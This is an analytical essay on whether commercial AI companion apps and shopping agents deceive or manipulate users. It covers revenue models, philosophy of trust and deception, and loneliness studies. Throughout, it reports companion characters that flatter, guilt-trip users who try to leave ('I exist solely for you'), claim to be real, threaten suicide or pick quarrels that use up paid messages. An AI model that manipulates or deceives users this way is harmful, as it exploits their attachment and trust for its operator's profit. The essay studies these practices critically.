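# Trust and deception in commercial AI companions and service agents

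## Companion apps, service agents and how they earn money

A companion app offers an ongoing relationship with an AI character marketed as a friend, partner or confidant. A service agent is an AI system that a company uses to help customers with tasks such as shopping or getting support. Both usually run on a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible replies. Companies run most of them for profit. Philosophers, marketing researchers and lawyers disagree about whether earning money from simulated warmth is deceptive, and those who think it is disagree about where the deception lies.

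Replika is one of the best-known companion apps. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) walks through the five companion apps with the most users in November 2025 and describes what a new user encounters. A new Replika user answers a long survey about wishes and mental health, then designs a single character, which appears as an animated figure in a room the user can decorate. A "diary" lists what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away. Rufus, the shopping assistant that Amazon introduced in its app in 2024, is a service agent. A shopper might ask which tent would suit a wet weekend. Rufus compares a few sold on Amazon and suggests one, and the exchange ends when the shopper buys a tent or gives up.

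The operator of a companion app wants the exchange to continue. In *Explaining companion chatbot*, a guide for people who buy advertising, Rijo (2026) calls the depth and duration of the relationship the commercial metric of the whole category. Rijo describes three layers that a company wraps around the language model, consisting of a definition of the character, a store of memories from earlier conversations, and a set of humanlike cues. Court documents filed in Texas in December 2024 listed the cues at Character.AI, a service on which users create and share characters. The cues included typing indicators, an "um" or "uh" in the speech, and pauses that imitate a person composing a message. These cues make the user more likely to take an answer as coming from a person, but they do not improve the answer.

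California and New York define AI companions in roughly the same way, and both states' laws exclude customer service bots. California's statute of October 2025 covers systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. New York's covers systems that keep information across sessions, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions and carry on a dialogue about personal matters.

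People also use general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as companions, so the line between companion apps and other products is less clear in practice. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a report from a Stanford workshop that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, helped to organise, describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category". The strength of users' attachment may still differ between products. *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School AI Institute summary of a May 2026 working paper by the marketing researcher Julian De Freitas, mentions a study in which Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone in their lives except a family member. Users of a general assistant ranked it below their human relationships. People choose these products for themselves, so the gap could come from the design of Replika or from the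 kind of person who downloads it.

### The market

People confided in computer programs long before there was a market for companion apps. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by turning a user's sentences into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it. Microsoft launched the social chatbot Xiaoice in China in 2014. Replika followed in 2017 and grew out of a chatbot that its founder had built from a dead friend's messages. Character.AI opened to the public in 2022.

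The number of companion apps then rose sharply. Rauh and colleagues report 16 active apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. The last figure is from the analytics firm Appfigures, which counted only apps that earned revenue; 128 of them had come out that year. Indicator's *ai companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* later put the number in the app stores at almost 500. Deepsee.io, a firm that checks the quality of advertising space, counted 4,346 in 2026, so the total depends heavily on how one defines a companion app.

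Companion apps earn little by the standards of the technology industry, but their revenue is growing fast. By July 2025, according to figures that Rijo collects, users had spent $221 million on the apps and downloaded them roughly 220 million times. They spent $82 million of that in the first half of 2025, and the top tenth of apps took 89% of the revenue. A year later, romantic and adult apps alone brought in $162.8 million in six months.

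Far more people use AI for companionship than pay for it. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The same question covered looking things up (82%) and asking for advice (68%), so the 33% describes a way of using AI rather than the share who are customers of companion apps. Those who had used AI as a companion reported more loneliness than others, though the survey cannot show whether the loneliness or the use came first. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) says that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant social or emotional interactions with general assistants and similar tools. A third of that group, or about one in eleven of all adult internet users,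 think of the bot as a friend.

### What each source of income rewards

Monetisation is how a product turns use into income. The Harvard Business School AI Institute notes that many consumer AI apps monetise engagement. But "engagement" covers several kinds of user behaviour, and companies do not earn money from all of them in the same way.

A subscription brings in money when a free user upgrades and again each month until the user cancels. Character.AI, for example, has a free basic tier and a paid tier at $9.99 a month. Fewer than 5% of users across the category subscribe, according to Deepsee.io. Companies therefore have an incentive to persuade users to upgrade and then keep them subscribed. Long conversations don't in themselves increase subscription revenue, because the price is flat, and every reply uses computing time. But the company gains if users would miss a character too much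 to leave. The wish to reduce churn, the loss of users, is one reason researchers are so interested in manipulative farewells, which are replies to a goodbye that use guilt, curiosity, pressure or restraint to keep the user talking.

With in-app currency, the user buys coins or gems with real money and spends them on, for example, clothes for the character or more and better generated images. Rauh and colleagues found such currencies in all five apps they studied. They say that users lose track of how much real money they have spent and tend to end up with "loose change", a balance they can use only by coming back. The income grows with the number of small purchases and has no monthly ceiling. Companies also give currency away to train habits. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users some for their first visit each day, and Linky and Paradot give more to users who switch on notifications. One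 of the five apps, Linky, also has games of chance in which users spend currency to draw cards of varying rarity. Indicator quotes an estimate that Linky's developers took in $700,000 through in-app purchases in a single month.

Advertisers pay for attention, so an app that runs advertisements earns more when people visit often, stay longer and send more messages, even if they never buy anything from it. More than 95% of users are on free tiers, and Rijo calls the resulting pressure to advertise "structural". HiWaifu, an app built around anime characters, plays a full-screen video advertisement that cannot be skipped each time a user opens a chat, so the company sells more advertising when users open chats more often. Newer advertisements appear inside the conversation and match its subject, which puts a price on what users talk about as well as how long they talk. The start-up Kontext raised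 $10 million in April 2025 to place advertisements of this kind. They are still the smaller business, and the research firm EMARKETER expects more than 80% of American spending on AI advertising in 2026 to go to space beside AI content rather than inside chats. Advertising in general assistants raises the same issue for many more people.

A sales commission is a share of the price of whatever the user buys on a recommendation. It is the natural model for service agents, along with the profit a shop makes when its own agent sells its goods. Commissions depend on a completed purchase and rise with the price, so they encourage upselling, which means steering the user towards a more expensive product, a higher tier or an extra purchase. If some sellers pay higher commissions than others, there is also an incentive to recommend their products. Returned goods and lost customers weaken these incentives,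 but only where buyers can tell afterwards that the advice was bad.

User data is the least visible source of income. A company can use conversations to train its models, target its advertising or supply data to partners, so it benefits when users disclose more. Rauh and colleagues found wording in the privacy policies of Linky and Nomi that allows the use of data for "any purpose", and they noticed that some entries in Replika's diary seemed to prompt users to reveal more about themselves. The amount each of the five companies earns from this data is not public.

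Few apps rely on only one of these sources, and the mix affects how often a company wants its customers to return. A company that sells only flat subscriptions can do well with a customer who uses the app twice a week, feels better for it and renews. A company that sells video ad slots at the start of each chat has a reason to want that customer back the same evening. This incentive doesn't prove that the company manipulates its customers. They may return or renew because the product is good, as people return to a novel or a café.

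### Trust, deception and manipulation

The philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between reliance and trust, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), explains much of why it matters that a friendly product has a motive for being friendly. Relying on someone means counting on what they will do, while trusting them means counting on their goodwill towards you. In her example, Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily habits. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he did not take his walk for their sake. Trust makes people vulnerable in a different way, because it puts something they care about in another person's power and gives that person some discretion over how to look after it. Baier observes that someone who confides in a friend trusts her to listen and to keep the confidence, but not necessarily to do anything about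 the trouble.

Baier also gives the example of a shopkeeper, which fits commercial AI very closely. Customers rely on his concern for his profits to make him protect the food on his shelves from poisoners. She adds that they may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as that wish does not interfere with his profits. Relying on a seller's self-interest can be entirely reasonable, but problems arise when customers count on goodwill that conflicts with the seller's profits.

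Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that this is more careful than the way philosophers often summarise her view, which is that broken trust is felt as betrayal while failed reliance brings only disappointment. A user is disappointed when a companion app crashes, but may well feel betrayed on finding that the character's tender message was meant to sell an upgrade. That feeling alone does not prove that anyone owed the user loyalty.

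A language model may have no goodwill to give, so it can be unclear whom the user is trusting. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes two positions that help. Karen Jones argued in 1996 that only things with wills can be trusted, and she counted firms among them, so the company can be trusted even if the character cannot. Katherine Hawley defined trust without goodwill, as relying on people to meet a commitment. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and I eat the leftovers, I merely rely on him, but if he has led me to expect lunch, I can complain when there is none. For companion apps, the question on Baier's account is whether anyone behind the character wishes the user well. On Hawley's, it is what the company has promised, in its advertising and through the character's lines, which is much easier to answer from documents.

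Deception, in the usual philosophical sense, is intentionally causing someone to believe something false. Even a true statement can deceive if it is selective. Manipulation is harder to define. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, treat it as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses to subvert their power to decide. Other philosophers object that manipulation can be open, as in a guilt trip. Either wrong can occur without the other. An app that advertises an "infinite" memory and then forgets last week's conversation deceives its buyers without playing on their feelings. When a character pleads with a user not to cancel, the user may know it is a program, and so not be deceived, but still feel too guilty to cancel.

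Intentions are difficult to prove from outside a company, so auditors look for dark patterns, which they can check for on a screen. Rauh and colleagues use the definition from Arunesh Mathur, Mihir Kshirsagar and Jonathan Mayer (2021), in which a dark pattern is a design that changes choices or information to benefit the company at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. Someone still has to judge what counts as the user's expense, and the annotators did not always agree. For example, they disagreed about a chat message in which a character thanked the user after a purchase.

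Users' own impressions cannot settle such cases either. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 22% of American chatbot users said they had felt manipulated. The share who were actually manipulated could be higher, because people may not notice effective manipulation, or lower, because people can feel manipulated by an honest product.

### Friends and sellers

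*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people cope with attempts to persuade them. They draw on what they know about the subject, the persuader, and persuasion itself, which includes who tries to influence whom, why, and by what tactics. Their beliefs about persuasion itself are called persuasion knowledge. It grows with age and experience, and people use it to resist persuasion or to respond in a way that suits their own goals. The model's most useful idea is the "change of meaning", in which someone who recognises an action as a tactic starts to interpret it differently. For example, a shopper who is told that a coat looks wonderful on them may remember that the shop assistant earns commission, and then see the compliment as a sales technique.

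For this to happen, something has to remind the user of the commercial motive. In a shop, the price tags, till and uniforms do this. In a companion app, the payment screen may be days away from the affectionate message, and the character who seems to be speaking has no visible stake in the sale. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined nudged users to return regularly, in some cases with messages that expressed worry about their absence. A user who reads such a message as concern sees the relationship very differently from one who reads it as a reminder to log in. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, so recognising the commercial motive may spoil the comfort that users came for, even as it protects their money.

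The two readings imply different rules of conduct. The psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills distinguished exchange relationships, in which people give a benefit in return for a comparable one, from communal relationships, in which they respond to each other's needs without keeping accounts. In their 1979 experiment, male students helped an attractive woman with a task. Some learned that she was single and new to the university, which gave them reason to hope for a friendship with her. Others learned that she was married. She then either repaid the help or just thanked them. The men who learned she was married liked her better if she repaid them, while those who had reason to hope for a friendship liked her less, since prompt repayment is how people deal with strangers.

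Customers expect a shop to charge them, but would find it odd or even insulting if a friend billed them for listening. A companion app speaks as if the relationship were communal, like a friendship, but earns money through exchange, like a shop. Therapy also mixes the two, since clients expect real care from a therapist who charges by the hour, so the mixture is not plainly wrong. But the therapist's fee is in the open, and professional rules forbid most other ways of profiting from a client's dependence. A service agent's relationship with customers begins as an exchange, so they expect it to sell. Its friendliness becomes contentious when it leads them to take a recommendation as disinterested advice.

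### Three views of the wrong

One view is that selling simulated affection is inherently deceptive, because the company charges for signs of care that does not exist. Another is that paid AI companionship is an honest service, bought by adults who know they are talking to a program and value what it does for them. A third is that the wrong lies in a conflict of interest, because the company invites the kind of trust people give a friend but earns more by acting against its users.

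Some of the disagreement is philosophical, mainly over whether a display of feeling can deceive someone who knows it is artificial. Much of the rest depends on facts, including whether apps use attachment to keep users and sell to them. If they do, companionship is harder to defend as an honest service, and if they don't, the conflict-of-interest view is much weaker. How users react when they see the commercial motive helps show what they thought the relationship was. Disclosure would be an easy remedy if it protected them, but not if they keep following steered recommendations after a warning. The dispute also depends on what companies do with the things users confide, and on whether consumer law, which was written for recognisable sellers, already covers the problem.

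## The case that selling simulated affection is deception

Philosophers were arguing about simulated affection before anyone sold companion apps. By 2002 Sony had sold about 90,000 AIBOs, robot dogs that could chase a ball and show six "emotions" by wagging their tails or changing the colour of their eyes. Sony advertised AIBO as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts", not a toy. Some researchers were also proposing robot pets as company for lonely old people. In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2002) argued that this would be wrong.

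Sparrow argues that an owner whose dog greets them at the door is happy because the dog is happy. A robot feels nothing and can only appear happy, so an owner who gets the same comfort from it must be mistaken about it at some level, perhaps without realising. Sparrow thinks people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, but he considers the owner foolish rather than immoral. He judges the makers more harshly. He thinks they wrong owners if they intend them to grow attached because of false beliefs, or can foresee that they will. He compares robot pets to a machine that would convince bedridden grandparents that they were out dancing and skiing. Few people would find that acceptable, he says, even if the grandparents went along with it.

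The MIT psychologist Sherry Turkle makes a similar case about chatbots in *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*. She writes that a chatbot can deliver only "a performance of empathy", because it works by predicting words and has no stake in how the user's life goes. She is blunter in her 2026 book, *Artificial Intimacy*. In an essay about the book, also titled *Artificial Intimacy*, Cooperman (2026) quotes her as saying that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception".

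Money is secondary in these two arguments, although Sparrow mentions the commercial pressure to make robot pets emotionally involving, and Turkle says that Silicon Valley profits by keeping people at their screens. Muldoon and Parke (2025) focus on the business model in *Cruel companionship*. They describe an "engagement-wellbeing paradox", in which a company promises relief from loneliness but can earn more if its users stay lonely. The title adapts "cruel optimism", the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's term for when the thing people hope will make them happy gets in the way of their happiness.

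Muldoon and Parke think this can happen to companion app users in several ways. Constant affirmation makes using the app a habit, and then the user's main way of coping with bad feelings. Only the user is emotionally exposed, and the company can change the character's personality or add charges whenever it likes. Time spent with an undemanding partner may also leave the user less able to deal with people. Muldoon and Parke write more about exploitation and illusion than about deception, rely largely on other people's studies, and accept that not every user is affected. But they give a detailed account of who gains from the user's mistake, which the older argument lacked.

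### The argument step by step

None of these writers sets the argument out in premises. A strong version that draws on all of them would go like this:

1. The character expresses care for the user.
2. The user acts on that expression, for example by staying, confiding or paying.
3. What governs the character's output is the company's interest, rather than concern for the user.
4. So the expression misleads the user about something that matters to them, namely whose interests the conversation serves.

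The argument also assumes that people normally take an expression of care as a sign that the speaker wants what is good for them. People certainly do this with each other. If a friend in a bar says "stay a bit longer", I assume that she is enjoying my company, and I would feel differently if I learned that the bar was paying her to keep people drinking. To count as deception in the usual philosophical sense, the company must also intend to mislead, though consumer law has its own test. Sparrow, however, also blames makers for false beliefs that they foresee but do not intend.

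Characters clearly express care. Muldoon and Parke quote Replika's slogan, "the AI companion who cares", and Nomi's promise of a companion with "Memory and a Soul". It is less clear that users are supposed to believe these expressions. An actor who declares his love on stage is not lying, and a user who writes a romantic scene with a character may be doing something similar. In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* (2016), Raffaele Rodogno draws on philosophical work about why people feel for fictional characters, and argues that feelings for robot pets need not be sentimental.

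The comparison with fiction works less well when the character denies being fictional. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. One woman's companion told her that its existence was "simply the truth". Another woman asked her companion whether he would find her if he came into the real world. He said he would, and she concluded that "he probably really did love me". The comparison doesn't fit advertising slogans either, because in them the company is addressing a customer.

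The same interviews show users acting on their companions' expressions of care. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but the character's farewell made her doubt it. When a student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he broke off to ask what was worrying it. Chen and Hiniker interviewed only 16 people, a few of whom they found through public posts, so the study cannot show how common such reactions are. The argument can still apply to users who react this way.

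It is much harder to show that the company's interest governs the output. Muldoon and Parke infer it largely from incentives, and they accept that serving users well can also be profitable up to a point. Clingy messages can have other causes, such as training on novels, scripts and forum posts, which are full of jealous lovers. The worst message that Chen and Hiniker report, a threat of suicide when a woman tried to break up with her companion, came from a user-made character based on a mentally ill figure in a book. The student's anxious companion was ChatGPT, and the one that insisted on its own existence was DeepSeek. Both are general assistants, which Muldoon and Parke leave out of their account because the financial incentives behind them are so different. An alarming message alone therefore doesn't show that anyone tuned the software to produce it.

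Another user's experience is more suggestive. Her AI boyfriend would block her when they argued, and she had to win him back. This used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more. But only the company's records could show whether anyone designed the quarrels with the message limit in mind. Audits that run the same test on many apps provide better evidence than anecdotes.

The company clearly does control the character, however. In early 2023 Luka, which makes Replika, briefly removed erotic role-play from its characters. Muldoon and Parke recount that some users were so distraught that the moderators of Reddit forums posted suicide prevention information. Nothing had happened between these users and their characters to explain the sudden coldness. The episode supports the premise that the company decides how the character behaves and can put its own interests first at any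 time. It does not support the stronger premise that profit shapes each reply, and removing a feature that users loved was unlikely to keep them. The weaker premise still supports part of the case for deception, because an affectionate message misleads users who think the affection depends only on how they and the character get on.

### Danaher's three kinds of deception

In *Robot Betrayal*, John Danaher defines robot deception as the use of a signal in a way that violates people's normal expectations of such signals and serves some further purpose, either the robot's own or someone else's. He distinguishes three kinds by what the misleading signal is about. He is writing about machines with bodies, but the same distinctions apply to characters in an app.

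We can test this on the sentence "I exist solely for you", a manipulative farewell. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) gives it as an example of what companion apps told users who were trying to leave.

External state deception gives a false impression of the world outside the robot. Danaher's example is a medical robot that misleads patients about their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment. "I exist solely for you" is mainly about the speaker, so it doesn't fit this category very well. But it also misstates a fact about the outside world if many people chat with the same character. Danaher sees nothing special about robots in this kind of deception and thinks the rules for people should apply.

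In superficial state deception, a robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks. On this reading, "I exist solely for you" expresses devotion the robot doesn't feel. This is Turkle's main worry, but Danaher thinks it is usually not deception. We can't look inside our partners' minds, so we judge whether they love us by what they say and do. Danaher argues that we should judge robots the same way, a view he calls ethical behaviourism. If a robot's loving behaviour is full and consistent enough, we are justified in treating its love as genuine. This is a claim about evidence, and he takes no position on what love is. Appearances can still mislead people who check too few of them. Eyes painted on a robot don't show that it can see, and a robot that is affectionate one day and acts against its user's interests the next may be a false friend.

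I doubt that behaviour should count for as much with a language model as it does with a person. Developers train these models on human writing, so we would expect them to produce the language of love whether or not they felt anything. Danaher reasonably says that what a thing is made of should not outweigh how it behaves, but the reason for the behaviour seems more relevant than the material. We would also discount a husband's tenderness if we learned that he had rehearsed it from a script to get an inheritance.

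In hidden state deception, a robot conceals a capacity or state that it does have. Danaher borrows the example of a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording them. If a company has tuned its characters to delay goodbyes, "I exist solely for you" hides that purpose. This is worse than silence, because "solely" means that the character serves no one else. Danaher suggests asking whose motives the robot's signals serve, and he names this question after Cyrano de Bergerac. In Edmond Rostand's play, Roxane falls in love with a suitor who is a front for Cyrano, the real writer of his love letters. A concealed motive can be benign, so discovering one does not prove that the robot or its maker has done wrong.

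Danaher thinks hidden state deception can be a form of betrayal. He relies on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin and thick relations, which is close to the distinction between exchange and communal relationships. Thick relations, such as friendship, rest on a shared history and sense of belonging, and they carry a duty of loyalty. Betrayal undermines them, typically by involving a third party, as an affair does. Danaher argues that a companion robot can have a thick relation with its user, partly because companies market it for that role. The company is then the third party, and it can't defend the robot's deception by claiming that the robot was always loyal to its maker.

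The other two kinds of deception are less likely to amount to betrayal. A robot that misleads its user about the outside world may not have hidden anything about itself or its loyalties, although Danaher accepts that constant bad advice from a companion could undermine the relationship too. He thinks a robot's displays of feeling are usually not deceptive, so they are not a betrayal merely because they come from a robot.

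Danaher's account is hard to combine with Turkle's. He argues that if all relationships with robots are fake, we can't easily explain what is so bad about a robot's betrayal. I think this is too strong. A woman who loses her savings to a romance fraudster never had the relationship she thought she had, but the fraudster still betrayed her trust. In the same way, a company can betray users who trusted it, even if there was never anyone behind the character.

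### Users who know that it is a program

Most users know they are talking to a program, so an obvious objection is that nobody is deceived. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that "very few users" in her ongoing research are unaware that they are talking to an AI. Turkle describes a college reunion in June 2024 where she demonstrated ChatGPT's new voice by telling it how sad and stressed she was, and got a warm reply. She spent the rest of her talk arguing that chatbots cannot know or hear us and do not care about us. Over the next few days, her classmates still asked her to help them put ChatGPT on their phones.

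Sparrow answers that people who love a robot as they would love a real pet must subconsciously hold false beliefs about it. Muldoon and Parke use the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief" for an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes. For example, someone on a glass floor may tremble even though they know it will hold. One of the men Chen and Hiniker interviewed had a similar reaction when his AI companion said she wished she could cook for him. He said that they both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists".

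An alief is not a false belief, so a company that triggers one has not deceived anyone in the usual sense, though it may have manipulated them by exploiting a reflex. If users instead hold the subconscious beliefs that Sparrow proposes, the company would have deceived them, but his only evidence for those beliefs is the feelings they are meant to explain. Such feelings are weak evidence, because people also cry at films without secretly believing that the characters are real.

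A better answer is that users can know the character is a program without knowing what the company has tuned it to achieve. A driver who knows that a satnav is a computer may have no idea that its maker gets a commission from the petrol station on the suggested route. Similarly, a user may know that "I exist solely for you" comes from a program, but assume that the program is designed to give them what they came for, such as comfort or good company. If the company chose that kind of reply because it keeps people chatting, the user is wrong about something that could affect whether they stay. This answer doesn't depend on subconscious beliefs or on whether machines have feelings, and it would hold even if Danaher were right about robot love.

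Even if every adult knows that companies want to make money, as defenders of the apps might reply, that knowledge does not tell users which messages serve that purpose. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her companion's unprompted messages "may partly be the platform trying to nudge me into chatting". She had noticed the commercial motive but still partly explained the messages by the character's needs, adding that he might feel alive only when he was talking to her.

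The defenders have a stronger argument if they question whether the hidden aim matters to users. If a user found out exactly how the company had tuned the replies and carried on as happily as before, it would be difficult to argue that the company had misled that user about anything important. The charge of deception therefore depends partly on how real users react when they learn about the aim.

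### Whether all simulated warmth is wrong

The four-step argument applies only to warmth that serves an aim the company has not disclosed. It would not apply to a charity's free companion that had the same affectionate manner but no advertising, no use of personal data and no tuning to prolong conversations, because there would be no company interest for the affection to hide. Charging for warmth is not enough for the argument to apply either, since people also pay human carers who are kind to them.

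Turkle's objection is much broader, because the charity's character would still say "I" and perform empathy it did not have. MIT News quotes her telling CNN that AI offers "connection without vulnerability", which would be as true of a free companion as of a paid one. Sparrow would also object if the charity could foresee that lonely people would become attached because of false beliefs. He would not mind if they only enjoyed the character as they might enjoy a television or a spinning top, and he accepts that his argument would no longer apply if a robot ever had a real personality. Muldoon and Parke's complaint about profit would not apply to the charity, but their claim that simulated care can't meet people's emotional needs still would. Danaher would probably see no deception, as long as the character behaved consistently.

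Bridget Todd, who made an audiobook about relationships with AI, says in Katie Couric Media's *The Real Problem With AI Companions* that the real issue is that companies deliberately simulate intimacy to gain power and profit, not whether users are confused about whether chatbots are alive. She objects to this business even though she thinks the risk of serious harm is fairly low for most healthy adults who turn to AI for intimacy.

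I think the broader objection covers too much. Hardly anyone is misled by an automated phone line that says "I didn't catch that". It is also not always clear that the program is responsible for a user's false belief. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, a review of Turkle's book, Gleick describes the biologist Richard Dawkins asking Claude what it was like to be Claude. It said it did not know whether it had an inner life, though it also called the conversation "genuinely engaging". Dawkins later told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" Gleick warns in the subtitle that the chatbot "is lying to you", but Dawkins's conclusion, if wrong, went well beyond what the program had told him. Laine Perfas (2026), in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, describes the same book as a response to a "fundamental lie we're telling ourselves", which puts more of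 the responsibility on users. Sparrow would still blame a company that encouraged users to deceive themselves.

The narrower objection has a different weakness, because a company could meet it with a notice. Suppose the company told users clearly, in the chat itself, that it had tuned its characters to keep them subscribed. If users read and understood this, the company would no longer be deceiving them about its aim, even if the characters still begged them to stay. Anyone who still objected would need a reason that did not depend on what users knew, such as Turkle's view that the affection is empty or Muldoon and Parke's view that the company is profiting from loneliness.

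## The case that paid AI companionship is an honest service

Defenders of companion apps would say that most customers don't need such a notice. They know they are talking to software, as nearly all participants did even in an experiment with AI sales agents. They choose the app, can usually try it for free, and see the price before they pay. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists Replika's prices as $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could then choose whether their character was a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. A customer who picks "spouse" from a paid menu almost certainly understands that the relationship is a product.

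Users also report benefits from the service they pay for. PsyPost's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children* quotes a 37-year-old woman as saying that her Replika, unlike her exes, "makes me feel valuable and wanted".

Care workers, therapists and many others earn a living partly by being warm. Defenders of AI companions can ask why a subscription should make an AI character's kindness deceptive if a wage doesn't do that to a care worker's kindness.

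This defence depends partly on whether the apps help people, which researchers have tested, and partly on how sound the comparison with human work is.

### Relief from loneliness

The best evidence of a benefit is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), which Julian De Freitas and three colleagues published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. Most of its designs and figures had already appeared in a working paper of the same title by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024).

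In one experiment, researchers asked people to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways and to rate their loneliness before and after on a scale up to 100. Some people chatted with "Jessie", a companion that the researchers built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Others chatted with Jessie but believed it was human, and a third group chatted with another participant. The rest watched YouTube or sat alone with their thoughts. The effect size, d, is the change divided by the typical spread of the scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

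| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI, knowing it was one | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Chatting with an AI, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 (lonelier) |

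The AI did about as well as the human, but the human was a stranger from the same pool of paid online workers, so the study didn't compare the AI with a friend. The groups were also small. The researchers had excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly because of one confusing question, although the results held when they included those people.

In the first two rows, people who knew that Jessie was a program still felt less lonely, and those who took it for a person gained only slightly more. Deception therefore does not seem necessary to relieve loneliness. The second group is unusual, however, because only 37% of the people who met the disguised program believed it was a person, and the researchers left out the rest.

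A longer experiment compared 314 people who talked to an improved Jessie for 15 minutes a day with 362 who only reported how lonely they felt. Over a week, the average session lowered loneliness from 36.6 to 30.7 (d = 0.20). After their chats, the people who talked to Jessie were significantly less lonely than the other group on four of the seven days. But the relief did not build up, because loneliness fell gradually in both groups over the week, at least as fast among those who did not talk to Jessie. The researchers call the reductions "momentary" in the abstract of the published version.

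The researchers also tested what made the companion helpful. They gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4: a caring companion, an efficient assistant that showed no emotion, or a limited bot that could handle only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant (the difference between them was d = 0.38), but did not fall with the limited bot. People rated the companion 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard, compared with 25 for the assistant. In a further test, 713 people answered the loneliness questions only after chatting, in case being asked beforehand had influenced their answers. The companion's users were still less lonely than the limited bot's users (d = 0.40). The published version adds that distraction and talking about oneself do not explain the effect on their own.

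These results are a problem for Turkle's objection to the "performance of empathy." That performance appears to be the part that helped, and a rule against it would probably remove much of the benefit.

These findings are less useful to the companies, because Jessie had no subscription, currency or advertisements. In that respect it was more like an imaginary charity's companion than like Replika. Its only nudge was to ask whether people were still there after two minutes of silence, and participants were paid to talk to it. De Freitas and colleagues warn that apps optimised for other purposes might not relieve loneliness in the same way.

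Reviews of commercial apps give the companies some support. Of 14,440 reviews of Replika, about a fifth mentioned loneliness, and those reviewers gave it 4.73 stars on average, compared with 3.96 from the others. But people who feel better are probably more likely to stay and write a review, and De Freitas and colleagues point out that lonely users may rate apps more generously.

### Effects over weeks and months

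An evening's relief is worth having, but someone who renews every month presumably hopes for more. The longer studies are less encouraging.

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a University of British Columbia trial in which some first-year students texted a random fellow student and others chatted with "Sam", a bot the researchers designed as an ideal supportive friend. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely over time. One possible reason is that a fellow student can become a friend, whereas contact with the anonymous stranger in De Freitas's experiment ended after 15 minutes.

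Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, report a much larger experiment with French adults. They asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other group carried on as usual. The AI group ended up lonelier and less satisfied with life, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the experiment included 12,365 people and that the AI group enjoyed the conversations. Their enjoyment weakens the defence more than the rise in loneliness does, because it suggests that customers may be right that they enjoy their chats and still misjudge how a month of chatting has affected them.

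A defender could reply that these people used AI because researchers told them to, and that someone who seeks out a companion may get more from it. That reply is weaker against *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), an experiment on people who already used AI by choice. The 306 who gave it up became less lonely than the 319 who kept it, and met other people in person more often. But participants had been using general assistants, often for purposes unrelated to companionship. Other results are inconclusive. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation and voice for four weeks and detected no significant effects on loneliness or on time with other people.

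*Love, Actually?* (2026), by Jiaming Jiang, George Loewenstein and three colleagues, reports the trial closest to the products in dispute, which tested how using an AI companion affects real-life romantic relationships. According to Chen and Hiniker's summary, it found that for some groups, investing in a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with people. Because the trial was randomised, the result can't be explained by withdrawn people being more likely to choose companions, which is the usual problem with surveys. The result applies only to some groups, so it does not show that companions harm the typical customer. It does identify a loss that is not part of the stated price and that users may not notice while they are enjoying the companion.

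The evidence that AI companions give short-term comfort is much stronger than the evidence that they cure loneliness. A seller could still honestly offer comfort, as cinemas and pubs do.

### Paid warmth between people

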